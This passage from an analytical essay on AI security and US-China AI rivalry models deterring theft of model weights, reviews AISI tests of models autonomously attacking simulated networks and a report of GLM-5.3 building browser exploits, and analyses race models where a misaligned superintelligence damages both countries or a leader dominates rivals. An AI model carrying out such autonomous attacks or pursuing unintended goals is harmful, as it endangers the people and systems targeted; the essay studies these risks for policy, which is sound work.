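The first unit of effort is the most productive, because each further unit adds less to the chance of winning. At the very start, effort brings in $vr/(m\mu)$ per unit. If that is no more than $c_A$, the attacker does best not to search at all. The defender therefore deters the attack when

$$m\mu \ge \theta, \qquad \text{where } \theta = \frac{vr}{c_A}.$$

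This sufficiency threshold rises with the value of the target and the attacker's skill. Suppose $\theta$ is 4 and time is measured in months. If the defender takes an average of two months to find a weakness and two months to end a break-in, both rates are 0.5, and the attacker wins the race 75% of the time. If both rates rise to 2, so each task takes about two weeks, the attacker doesn't try.

Let $\kappa$ be the cost of raising the discovery rate by one unit, $\eta$ the cost of raising the repair rate by one unit, and $m_0$ and $\mu_0$ the rates the defender starts with. When both rates have to rise, the cheapest way to reach the threshold costs

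$$2\sqrt{\kappa\eta\theta} - \kappa m_0 - \eta\mu_0.$$

With unit costs of 1 and starting rates of 0.5, a threshold of 4 costs 3. If the threshold doubles, the cost rises to about 4.7. It does not double, because the two rates multiply, so raising both by 41% is enough. A defender that improves only its discovery rate loses this advantage:

| Threshold $\theta$ | Each rate, if both improve | Cost, if both improve | Cost, if only discovery improves |
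|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 15.5 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 31.5 |

Deterring an attack isn't always the defender's cheapest choice. Suppose a break-in costs a company 10 a month. At a threshold of 4, paying 3 for deterrence is its best option. At a threshold of 8, deterrence costs 4.7, but the company could instead spend about 2.8 on security and accept a 37.5% chance of a break-in. It would lose another 1.4 on average, for a total of 4.2.

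A company makes this choice by counting only its own losses. If the same break-in would cost the whole country 100 a month, the government would want deterrence at a price the company has no reason to pay. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends public investment in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially, and the difference between a company's losses and the country's is a good reason for it.

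### When the attacker is a state

Majumdar and Chavan built their model for attackers of AI systems in general, including people who trick a chatbot into misbehaving, not for rival states, and their numbers are illustrative. The threshold for deterring a state would probably be much higher. Foreign governments may value a frontier model far more than a criminal would, and RAND notes that an extra operation costs them little once they have built reusable tools. If the prize were worth 100 times as much and effort cost a tenth as much, $\theta$ would rise from 4 to 4,000. In the earlier example, the cost of deterrence would rise from 3 to about 125.

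Theft also fits the model poorly. The model's attacker earns money only while it has access, so a quick repair cuts its profit. A thief keeps the stolen weights after the defender has thrown it out. If the prize is a single sum $V$, the same reasoning gives the condition

$$m \ge \frac{Vr}{c_A}.$$

The discovery rate needed for deterrence does not depend on the repair rate, and it doubles if the attacker becomes twice as productive. Limiting outgoing data makes repair useful again. If copying the whole file takes 200 days and the defender needs 50 days on average to notice and end a break-in, with the same chance of doing so each day, the attacker has only about a 2% chance of getting the whole file. This reduces both the attacker's expected prize and the discovery rate needed to deter it by a factor of more than 50. Slowing down the copying can therefore strengthen deterrence more than adding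 another team of testers.

The model also assumes that the attacker can see how good the defences are. A developer has good reasons to hide the details of its security, but a rival that underestimates the defences may attack anyway.

### How fast attackers are improving

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. One test is a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this model, announced by Anthropic in April 2026, was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. By May, a newer version had completed the corporate network attack in six of ten attempts and solved a second simulation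 that no model had completed before.

AISI also estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, then revised the doubling time to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Because they succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks, and there were only six of those, AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

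These figures can illustrate how the deterrence threshold might move, though nobody has measured the connection. Suppose $r$, the attacker's productivity, doubles whenever the length of task doubles, and nothing else changes. The cost of deterrence in the earlier example would then grow as follows:

| | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3.0 | 3.0 |
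| After one year | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| After two years | 10.3 | 22.5 |

The discovery rate itself would have to rise almost sixfold in the first year, at the faster pace, against a thief who wants a single file. The six months in which the Task Force aims to switch on SL5 would also be longer than one doubling, so a company would have to prepare for the attackers it expected to face once the switch was complete.

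The table has limited value as a forecast. A model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as productive in a real attack. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and the models started with access to them and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The most capable states may also gain less from these models than ordinary criminals do, because they already employ the experts whose work the models are learning to imitate. Still, the results establish that a defence that was good enough against automated attacks in 2025 needs testing again.

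### AI on the defender's side

The table holds the defender's abilities constant, but AI helps defenders too. In *Tipping the Scales*, a CNAS study, Withers (2025) concludes that AI has so far helped defenders on balance. Break-ins often spread faster than people can read the first alerts, and AI can respond just as fast. It can also watch large networks around the clock, which no human team can do. Defenders can share what they learn and use the same tools openly, while attackers have to work in secret.

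The early practical gains from AI in cyber defence were modest. In March 2024, a senior Pentagon security official said he had looked for uses and was "not seeing too many." A pilot study by the American government's cybersecurity agency that July found that AI tools worked best as a supplement to existing ones, and sometimes added very little. But by May 2026, AISI was reporting that defenders had used the newest models to make significant advances in finding vulnerabilities.

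In Majumdar and Chavan's model, a defender can keep up without improving as fast as the attacker. If the attacker becomes 5.9 times as productive in a year, the defender needs to become only about 2.4 times as good at both discovery and repair for the same money, because the two gains multiply to roughly 5.9. If only discovery improved, it would have to become 5.9 times as good. AI that finds flaws quickly is therefore much more valuable if the organisation can also remove intruders quickly, which may depend on staff and authority as much as on software. Against the theft of a single file, the defender would again need a 5.9-fold improvement.

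Withers gives three reasons why the balance could shift towards attackers. The first is the cost of running the best models. Suppose a thorough check of one software component costs $10,000. A defender with 1,000 components must spend $10 million to check them all, while an attacker can check just one. AISI's tests lend this some support, since models got further through the simulated attack the longer AISI let them run, up to the limit of its budget. According to Withers, the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year, so defenders may be able to run last year's best model everywhere while attackers run this year's on a single target. The problem is smaller for widely used software, where one company can pay for the check and every customer gets the repair.

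His second concern is an attack that AI conducts from start to finish. Sophisticated operations have needed months of preparation and thousands of hours of labour, which is partly why Russian cyberattacks played a modest role in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If AI removes that delay, a government could launch a serious cyberattack when it would be most useful, and defenders would have less time to notice the preparations. In the model, reducing the time and labour needed for an attack lowers $c_A$ and so raises the threshold.

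Unreliable AI also hurts defenders more than it hurts attackers. An attacker whose tool fails can usually try again, but a defender whose tool wrongly shuts down a hospital's network has caused the same harm as an attack. Defenders will therefore want people to check what the AI does, and those checks slow down repairs.

Defenders can gain time if they get the best models first, as Anthropic's trusted partners did with Mythos. In 2025, open-weight models trailed the frontier by six to ten months in AISI's cyber tests, and the gap has since narrowed. That delay gives defenders a few months to find and fix vulnerabilities with the new model before criminals have a similar one. It doesn't protect them against a rival state that has its own frontier model.

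### Punishing attacks on AI

A government can also threaten to punish states that attack its AI companies. When Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts to identify the most important priorities in AI security, the top priority was a national deterrence strategy, which the paper describes as clear government policies to discourage other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. The panel was small, and some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, though a government deterrence policy is not an obvious product for them. Deterrence is not among the panel's ten most cost-effective priorities, a ranking that also accounted for the effort required and how much others were already doing.

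Adding a penalty to the discovery-and-repair model shows what such a policy might contribute. Suppose a successful attacker faces a penalty $K$ with probability $R$. The condition for deterrence becomes

$$m \ge \frac{r}{c_A}\left(\frac{v}{\mu} - RK\right).$$

When $v$ is 4 and the other quantities are 1, the defender needs a discovery rate of 4 if there is no threat of a penalty. A penalty of 8 imposed after a quarter of successful break-ins averages 2 per successful break-in, which cuts the required rate to 2. The threat therefore saves the defender money, but the mild penalties likely to follow a theft would save it very little.

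Theft is also unlikely to be punished. Advanced intruders often go unnoticed for years, and Withers points out that even when investigators identify the culprits, they may struggle to prove that a government approved the operation. Since 2018, the US military's Cyber Command has relied less on threats and more on "persistent engagement", operating inside rivals' networks and disrupting attacks before they begin. Threats of punishment are better suited to deterring sabotage, because a developer will usually notice that its data centre has stopped working, and its government can treat the damage as an attack. Stealing a model leaves the original in place, so the victim may learn of the theft only when a rival's system is suspiciously similar.

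## Measuring the gap between American and Chinese AI

Analysts follow the gap between American and Chinese AI more closely than any other. By late 2026, most published estimates put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the best American ones. These estimates all measure parity. A sufficiency test would have to estimate how an attack by one country on the other would turn out, which is harder.

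### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores 158. Points are meaningful only relative to other scores on the index, so the eight-point difference does not mean that GPT-5.5 is 8% more capable than GPT-5.

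Epoch used the index to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

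"Not significantly better" is a lenient test for the open model. Every score has a margin of error, so Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted the open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

Comparing open and closed models is also only a rough substitute for comparing China and the United States. The best open-weight model in Epoch's data, Kimi K2.6, is Chinese and scored 151.6. Some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, but that one scored only 149.1, so leaving it out makes little difference.

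### From points to months

The frontier has recently risen by about 14 points a year on this index. At that rate, a four-month lag is worth

$$14 \times \frac{4}{12} \approx 4.7 \text{ points}.$$

Epoch also measured the gap directly as 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, that is a lag of about seven months, with an interval from six months to more than nine. Much of the difference comes from the generous test, which counts an open model as caught up while its score is still lower. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make a similar gain, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The same set of scores can therefore support a lag of four, six, seven or eight and a half months.

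Other indices add to the spread of estimates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the company Artificial Analysis and put GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, 3.4 months behind closed models. That figure measures how much earlier a closed model first reached the same score. GLM-5.2 scored 51 when the best closed model scored 60, and nobody could yet know how long it would take to reach 60.

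The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. A forum essay, *how far behind are open models*, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Epoch thinks open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively to public tests. But researchers often run private tests through outside hosting companies, where Chinese models may perform worse than they should.

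AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, are four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. On 70 short tasks, each testing a skill such as finding or exploiting a flaw, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. In long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when it was released, so V4-Pro is more than seven months behind on that kind of task.

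In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, a newer model, lagged by six to seven months on a separate cyber index.

| Measure | Model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| General capabilities index, generous test | Best open-weight model, January–May 2026 | 4 |
| General capabilities index, strict test | Best open-weight model, January–May 2026 | 6 |
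| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Long simulated cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations when it came out, but that it was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This assessment is consistent with every row of the table.

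### Why a lag cannot show whether an attack would succeed

The deterrence inequality does not include a lag in months. Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the target's defences, which AISI's simulations largely left out. AISI warns against using its results to draw conclusions about other capabilities.

Measuring the gap as a lag also leaves out price. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. The cheaper model could therefore make about 45 attempts for the price of one Opus 4.5 attempt. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, and the attempts were independent, it would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The first few failures might alert the defenders of a well-defended network, but repeated attempts could matter more than frontier capability when the targets are thousands of poorly defended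 networks.

One test comes much closer to measuring an outcome. In late October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, and the attacks required only one click from the victim. Although the model was six to seven months behind in cyber capability, it was good enough for this mission. Delivering fixes soon after they are published protects users from such attacks. A better American model would help only if someone used it to deliver fixes sooner or find the flaws earlier.

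The same lag can therefore be harmless or dangerous. Suppose Chinese models acquire a new method of attack seven months after American models do. If American hospitals need three months to protect themselves, they have four months to spare, but if they need a year, they are exposed for five months. One speaker in the Stanford FSI discussion *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* similarly says that even if the United States kept a lead of six to nine months, Chinese models would become a concern once they passed certain absolute levels of capability.

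A proper sufficiency test would specify the attacker, the target, the defences and a time limit, and record how often the attack achieved its purpose. Researchers can run such a test for attacks on a browser, but not for an attempt to destroy every Chinese missile launcher or to disable an American AI project for a year.

### What a rival can see, hide and misread

Governments mostly have to work with indirect indicators:

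| Indicator | What a rival can see | What can stay hidden | A likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Large data centres | What the machines are doing | Taking a commercial service for a secret training run |
| Chips | Factories, legal sales | Smuggling and illicit orders | Counting old chips as equal to new ones |
| Power | Power stations and grid connections | How much electricity goes to AI | Taking national output for AI capacity |
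| Benchmark scores | Results for released models | Unreleased models | Taking a high score for success in a real operation |
| Deployment | User numbers and downloads | Use inside companies and ministries | Taking a government's target for an achievement |
| Military integration | Purchase requests, exercises | How well the systems work | Taking a wish list for equipment in service |

Chip counts can be far off. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that Huawei obtained about 3 million chip dies, the pieces of silicon inside processors, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC despite American export controls. Even the highest estimates of smuggled chips were usually in the tens of thousands. The dies were about four years behind the American state of the art, but together they provided as much computing power as about 1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Counting only smuggled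 chips would have missed nearly all of this computing power, while counting each die as an H100 would have overstated it threefold.

Chris McGuire, a former American official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, says the quantity to watch is total computing power, the number of chips multiplied by their quality. Even chip quality is hard for outsiders to judge. McGuire says Huawei's best chip in 2025 roughly matched an H100 on paper but probably performed quite a bit worse in use.

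Total compute is also an imperfect guide to model quality. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the United States about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, but puts Chinese models only six and a half months behind. Epoch's data include a more extreme case. Epoch speculatively estimates that xAI used about 86 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as the Chinese company Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out six months later and scored slightly higher.

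In 2025, Heim predicted in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year while the United States kept its lead in total compute. That December, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 146.5 on Epoch's index, against 153.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Compute still matters, because more of it also lets a country serve more users and run more AI systems at once, which a test of a single model doesn't measure.

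Electricity generation is easier to observe than chip supply, but it is a weaker measure of AI capability. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply, and the country's AI developers are short of advanced chips and memory. Cheap power lowers the cost of running inefficient chips but does not relieve that shortage. Qian finds that people make similar mistakes about talent. Several prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

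Benchmarks become less useful for comparing countries as models improve. Scores on an Epoch test about assembling IKEA furniture rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, leaving only 20 points for later models to gain. When every leading model scores nearly 100%, the benchmark is saturated and two countries with unequal capabilities can look equal. A composite index reduces this problem only as long as someone keeps adding harder tests. But very hard tests can't reliably rank weak models, because those models all score near zero and their order is mostly noise.

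Unreleased models could make the true gap larger or smaller than it looks. Epoch says leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models, which would make the American lead larger than it estimates. China also has private models, which could make the lead smaller. Carlos Perez, a security specialist quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, says outsiders know little about them. The two effects cancel out only if the hidden American and Chinese models are ahead of their public counterparts by the same amount.

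Deployment figures often don't measure how much a model is used. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief reports 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and more than 180,000 models built from them, but one company can download a model a thousand times, or download it once and use it for everything. The article argues more convincingly that a military needs tested models that suit the task more than it needs the newest one. American certification can take over a year, which is longer than any of the lags in the table of estimates. If Chinese models were six months behind but entered service six months faster, American forces would gain no advantage from having better models.

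China publishes some evidence of what its armed forces want. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) accompanies a study of thousands of purchase requests that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. A request for an AI targeting system shows that some unit wants one, but not that a supplier delivered it, that it works, or that a commander would trust it.

Because AI is a general-purpose technology, no single number can measure ability at tasks as different as writing software, planning logistics and searching for submarines. Lonergan also points out that even the engineers who built a model find its reasoning hard to follow, and that governments have reasons to keep military systems secret. Both make it harder to deter a rival by demonstrating a capability. A country can parade a missile and still use it later, but if it demonstrates a flaw in a rival's network, the rival will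 repair it. A country might therefore have enough capability to deter an attack but be unable to convince its rival of this without losing some of that capability.

### The observability problem

MAIM, in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, depends on these indicators more than any other proposal does. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, gives four reasons to doubt that governments could observe each other well enough:

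1. Chips, compute and data centres are poor guides if progress comes from better algorithms, as with DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025.
2. A breakthrough may happen faster than spies can report it.
3. Work spread over many laboratories and sites is hard to follow.
4. Spying on a project to judge its progress looks much like stealing from it, and could itself cause a crisis.

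A government can then make two mistakes. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, take the stockpile for part of a superintelligence project, and sabotage it. Or it might miss a new design and fail to act against a real superintelligence project.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones, because real cases would be rare. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that a rival is close to superintelligence. Its opponent's intelligence service would detect this 90% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years when nothing was happening. If the alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is

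$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.1} \approx 16\%.$$

Five out of six alarms would be false. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise the chance that an alarm was real to about 65%, which is still uncomfortably low for attacking a nuclear power.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated part of this. They want states to learn to "distinguish between destabilizing AI projects and acceptable use", so that nobody attacks a data centre used only to serve customers. They expect espionage to be relatively easy, and a spy inside a laboratory could report a new algorithm that satellites couldn't detect. For a later period, when AI research may need fewer chips or less centralised sites, they suggest AI-assisted verification. The commentary replies that such tools don't exist yet and may arrive after the dangerous moment has passed.

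Their answer is fairly good for today's large, concentrated projects but weak for a fast recursion. MAIM's escalation ladder limits some of the damage from mistakes, since a false alarm that leads to a small cyberattack does less harm than one that leads to an air strike. But a government that fears losing everything within weeks may not start at the bottom of the ladder.

### The missile gap

Americans have misjudged a rival's technology before. In 1957, the US Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. According to Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of a Foreign Policy article, the forecast came from estimates of what Soviet factories could produce. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed "missile gap" in 1960. In fact, the United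 States had a large lead, and the Soviet Union had only a few operational intercontinental missiles, usually given as four. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed the likely launch sites, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

*Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) compares the claim that slowing American AI would let China win to the missile gap, and argues that people who make this claim misread Beijing's capabilities. The comparison partly holds. The Air Force treated factory capacity as if it were missiles, and some of the arguments Qian collects treat electricity, data or government plans as if they were frontier models. In both cases the United States was ahead while many Americans feared it was behind.

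But the fear that matters for policy is a little different. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whom Qian quotes, accepts that the United States leads. He argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. Whether he is right depends on the size of the gap and on both countries' speeds. If the gap is $G$ points, and Chinese and American models improve by $c$ and $u$ points a year, China catches up after

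$$T = \frac{G}{c-u}$$

years, provided $c$ is greater than $u$. With a gap of 8 points and Chinese progress of 14 a year, a complete American halt would last about seven months before China drew level. If the United States only halved its speed, China would need 14 months. It would also need 14 months if the United States stopped completely and Chinese progress fell by half. That last case is plausible, because Chinese developers rely on American chips and learn from American models, and a developer that copies the frontier gets less help as it approaches it. Nobody knows how much Chinese progress would slow.

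Vagle's missile comparison is a poor guide to the present gap. The Air Force forecast 500 Soviet missiles and there turned out to be four, so it was wrong by a factor of more than a hundred. The AI estimates differ by a factor of two or three, and all of them put China close enough to overtake the United States during a long American pause. The comparison is a better argument against the claim that China is already ahead than against the claim that an American lead of a few months could disappear.

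In a Washington Post column, *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) argues that falling behind in AI would be far worse than falling behind in missiles. A country short of missiles could build more, he says, but better AI helps to build better AI, so a country that lost the lead might never recover it. He takes the argument from Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, which sells AI-based weapons. The record so far doesn't support it, since American companies have led throughout, with far more compute, and China has still stayed within months of them since 2023. That could change if AI soon does most of its own research, and the past record would then be a poor guide to the size of the gap.

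Photographs of empty launch sites helped end the fear of a missile gap, but similar evidence may not be available for AI. A photograph of a data centre shows only the building, and even a complete count of the chips inside would not reveal which model they had trained or how good it was. A mistaken fear about AI could therefore last much longer.

### Proving that nothing is hidden

Governments could try to settle the matter by inspection. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with the talks in early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept,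 not a technical finding. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

A hypothetical example shows how little either number of inspections would have proved. Suppose instruments detect 70 suspicious tremors in a year, and five of them are secret tests. Three random inspections would have a 20% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 42% chance. Even with seven, a country that cheated would usually escape detection, and its results would then look the same as an honest country's. Choosing sites intelligently would improve the odds, but only visiting all 70 would prove that none was a test. Each visit would also give the inspectors another chance to spy.

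Daley's AI example is a deliberately demanding agreement in which the United States and China would have to declare, in advance, any training run above a set amount of compute. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint body would check them against lists of chips and ask for access when something looked wrong. The two countries could keep improving their AI, but with less risk of surprise.

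The agreement would need a nearly complete list of chips. If the list missed 5% of a stock equal to 1 million H100s, 50,000 would be unaccounted for, twice the roughly 25,000 processors that CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says OpenAI needed to train GPT-4. A secret training run on those chips would be far smaller than a modern frontier project, but better algorithms would make them more useful each year.

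The records needed for closer checks could show that there had been no secret training run, but they could also reveal how a laboratory trains its models or where it is vulnerable. Daley argues that better AI would make this worse, since inspectors could infer more secrets from the same records, though they could also detect more cheating. Limiting what inspectors see would leave more doubt, which domestic opponents could use to demand more inspections. Daley also argues that if a large lead might become permanent, the leading country would have no reason to warn its rival.

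### What Washington and Beijing say they want

Neither government has named a level of AI capability that would be enough. The White House called its 2025 plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so every month counted. CSIS describes export controls and industrial policy as a joint effort to widen the absolute gap in compute. This is a superiority standard with no stopping point. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, AI companies have helped spread the idea of a race, partly to resist regulation and win government contracts.

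China's stated aims have a clearer date, but they are no easier to turn into a threshold. In its 2017 plan, China set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. In March 2026, American intelligence agencies described the aim more strongly, as displacing the United States as the global leader by 2030. The two versions call for different responses, because China could become a world leader without displacing the United States.

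Much of Beijing's recent policy is about using AI more than advancing the frontier. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this both to government priorities and to the limits Chinese companies face. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Unlike the American goal, these targets would not change if the other country improved. But they are economic targets with no stated connection to deterring an attack, and the plan does not make clear what the percentages measure.

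## Races in which no retaliation is possible

A sufficiency threshold protects a weaker country only if that country can still seriously harm a rival that tries to dominate it. If the first country to build superintelligence could control all the others at once, a country one month behind would be no safer than one ten years behind. To be safe, a country would have to finish first or at the same moment as the leader. This is the strongest argument against any sufficiency threshold for AI, but it depends on assumptions that may not hold.

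### Why a bigger disaster does not slow the race

David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, sets out the mathematics in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He compares the AI race with a nuclear first strike. Suppose an attacker pays $I$ to act. With probability $\pi$ it disarms its enemy and wins a prize worth $V$. Otherwise the enemy retaliates and does damage $D$. The attacker breaks even when $\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I = 0$, so the prize must be worth at least

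$$V = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

Suppose an attacker loses 1 by acting and would lose another 100 if the defender retaliated. If its chance of disarming the defender, $\pi$, is 10%, it needs a prize worth 910 to justify attacking. If $\pi$ is 90%, it needs only about 12. The defender can raise the required prize by hiding its weapons, which lowers $\pi$, or by threatening more damage.

In the AI race, $\pi$ is the chance that a superintelligence is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend. An aligned system wins the whole prize for the country that deploys it. A misaligned system does damage $D$ to both countries, whoever deployed it. The country that deploys first can therefore expect $\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$, and the country that waits can expect $-(1-\pi)D$. The damage is the same in both cases, so it cancels out, and deploying first is better whenever the prize is worth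 more than

$$V = \frac{I}{\pi}.$$

With $I$ at 1, the two formulas give these minimum prizes:

| $\pi$ | First strike, damage of 100 | First strike, damage of 1,000 | AI race, any damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 910 | 9,010 | 10 |
| 50% | 102 | 1,002 | 2 |
| 90% | 12 | 112 | 1.1 |

A country may therefore deploy a system that it expects to do more harm than good. Suppose the system has a 90% chance of being aligned, the prize is worth 5 and a disaster would mean a loss of 100. The country expects to lose 6.5 by deploying, but it expects to lose 10 by letting its rival deploy instead. If a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, the expected losses are 96.5 and 100, so deploying is still better by 3.5. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", and it widens as the possible disaster gets worse.

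Fear of a disaster can even speed up the race if each country trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, a country that believes its own system is one percentage point safer expects to gain 1 by building first, which covers the whole cost of acting. It would then race even for a prize worth nothing. For the same reason, Tan doubts that a smaller AI accident would persuade governments to slow down. The accident might convince them that the danger is greater than they thought, but each could conclude that it had better build the system first.

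### Which assumptions would have to fail

The damage cancels out only because the rival is certain to deploy if the country waits. Let $q$ be the chance that it does. The minimum prize becomes

$$V = \frac{I + (1-q)(1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

This formula reduces to the one for the AI race when $q$ is 100% and to the one for a first strike when $q$ is zero. With a 90% chance of alignment and a possible loss of 100 from disaster, the minimum prize is 1.1 if the rival is certain to deploy, 6.7 if there is an even chance that it will, and 12 if it is certain not to. This helps to explain why a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, gives a more hopeful result. The model covers the period before a race begins, when both countries can still hold back. In it, mutual restraint can be stable if the loss from a disaster would exceed the gain from going first.

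A lower $q$ makes the leader more careful, but it doesn't protect the country that is behind. A leader that is years ahead can take its time, make sure its system is aligned, and then dominate everyone else. If the assumption that the system is aligned turns out to be wrong, the leader doesn't win, but its rivals are no safer.

The assumption that the winner takes everything matters more. Let $S$ be the share of the prize that goes to the country that comes second. The minimum prize for deploying first is then $I/((1-2S)\pi)$. With a 90% chance of alignment, it changes as follows:

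| Share for second place | Minimum prize |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 |
| 25% | 2.2 |
| 40% | 5.6 |
| 48% | 28 |
| 50% | No prize is large enough |

A quarter share of the prize only doubles the minimum. Deploying too early stops being attractive only when the shares are almost equal. Tan suggests a "windfall clause", a treaty under which the winner would share the profits of advanced AI. At 50%, both countries would get the same amount even if their AI was unequal, but the winner would have to honour the treaty after it no longer needed to.

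Immediate dominance is the assumption on which the case against a threshold most depends. Suppose the loser still has nuclear weapons when the winner tries to dominate it. If it retaliates with probability $R$ and does damage $K$ to the winner alone, the damage no longer cancels out, and the minimum prize is

$$V = \frac{I}{\pi} + RK.$$

In the earlier example, the prize is worth 100 and retaliation would do 400 in damage, so a 25% chance of retaliation is enough to deter. To reach that threshold, the loser needs nuclear forces that survive for long enough, but it does not need equally good AI. Even in Pimpale's scenario, the leader needs three to five years to build its missile defences. The threat of retaliation would also be more believable against an attempt at conquest than against the launch of a computer system, so it could deter the leader from using its AI to dominate others without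 stopping it from building the AI.

The model leaves out anything a rival might do before the race ends, including sabotage. A sufficiency threshold can therefore still exist if dominance takes time to achieve or if a rival can disable the project early enough. If neither condition holds, a country less capable than the leader can only hope that the leader will share the prize or not attack it.

### Promises from the leader

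The strategy of restraint that Patell and Guest propose depends on the United States convincing its rivals that it would leave them alone. They consider four kinds of costly signal, which are ways of making a promise more believable by attaching a cost to it:

| Signal | When the government pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, such as a public promise | Later, if it breaks the promise | Voters may not mind, and other countries may be too weak to punish it |
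| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | An aggressive government would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | An aggressive government would pay too |
| Reducible cost, such as a deposit | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | The deposit may be small compared with the prize |

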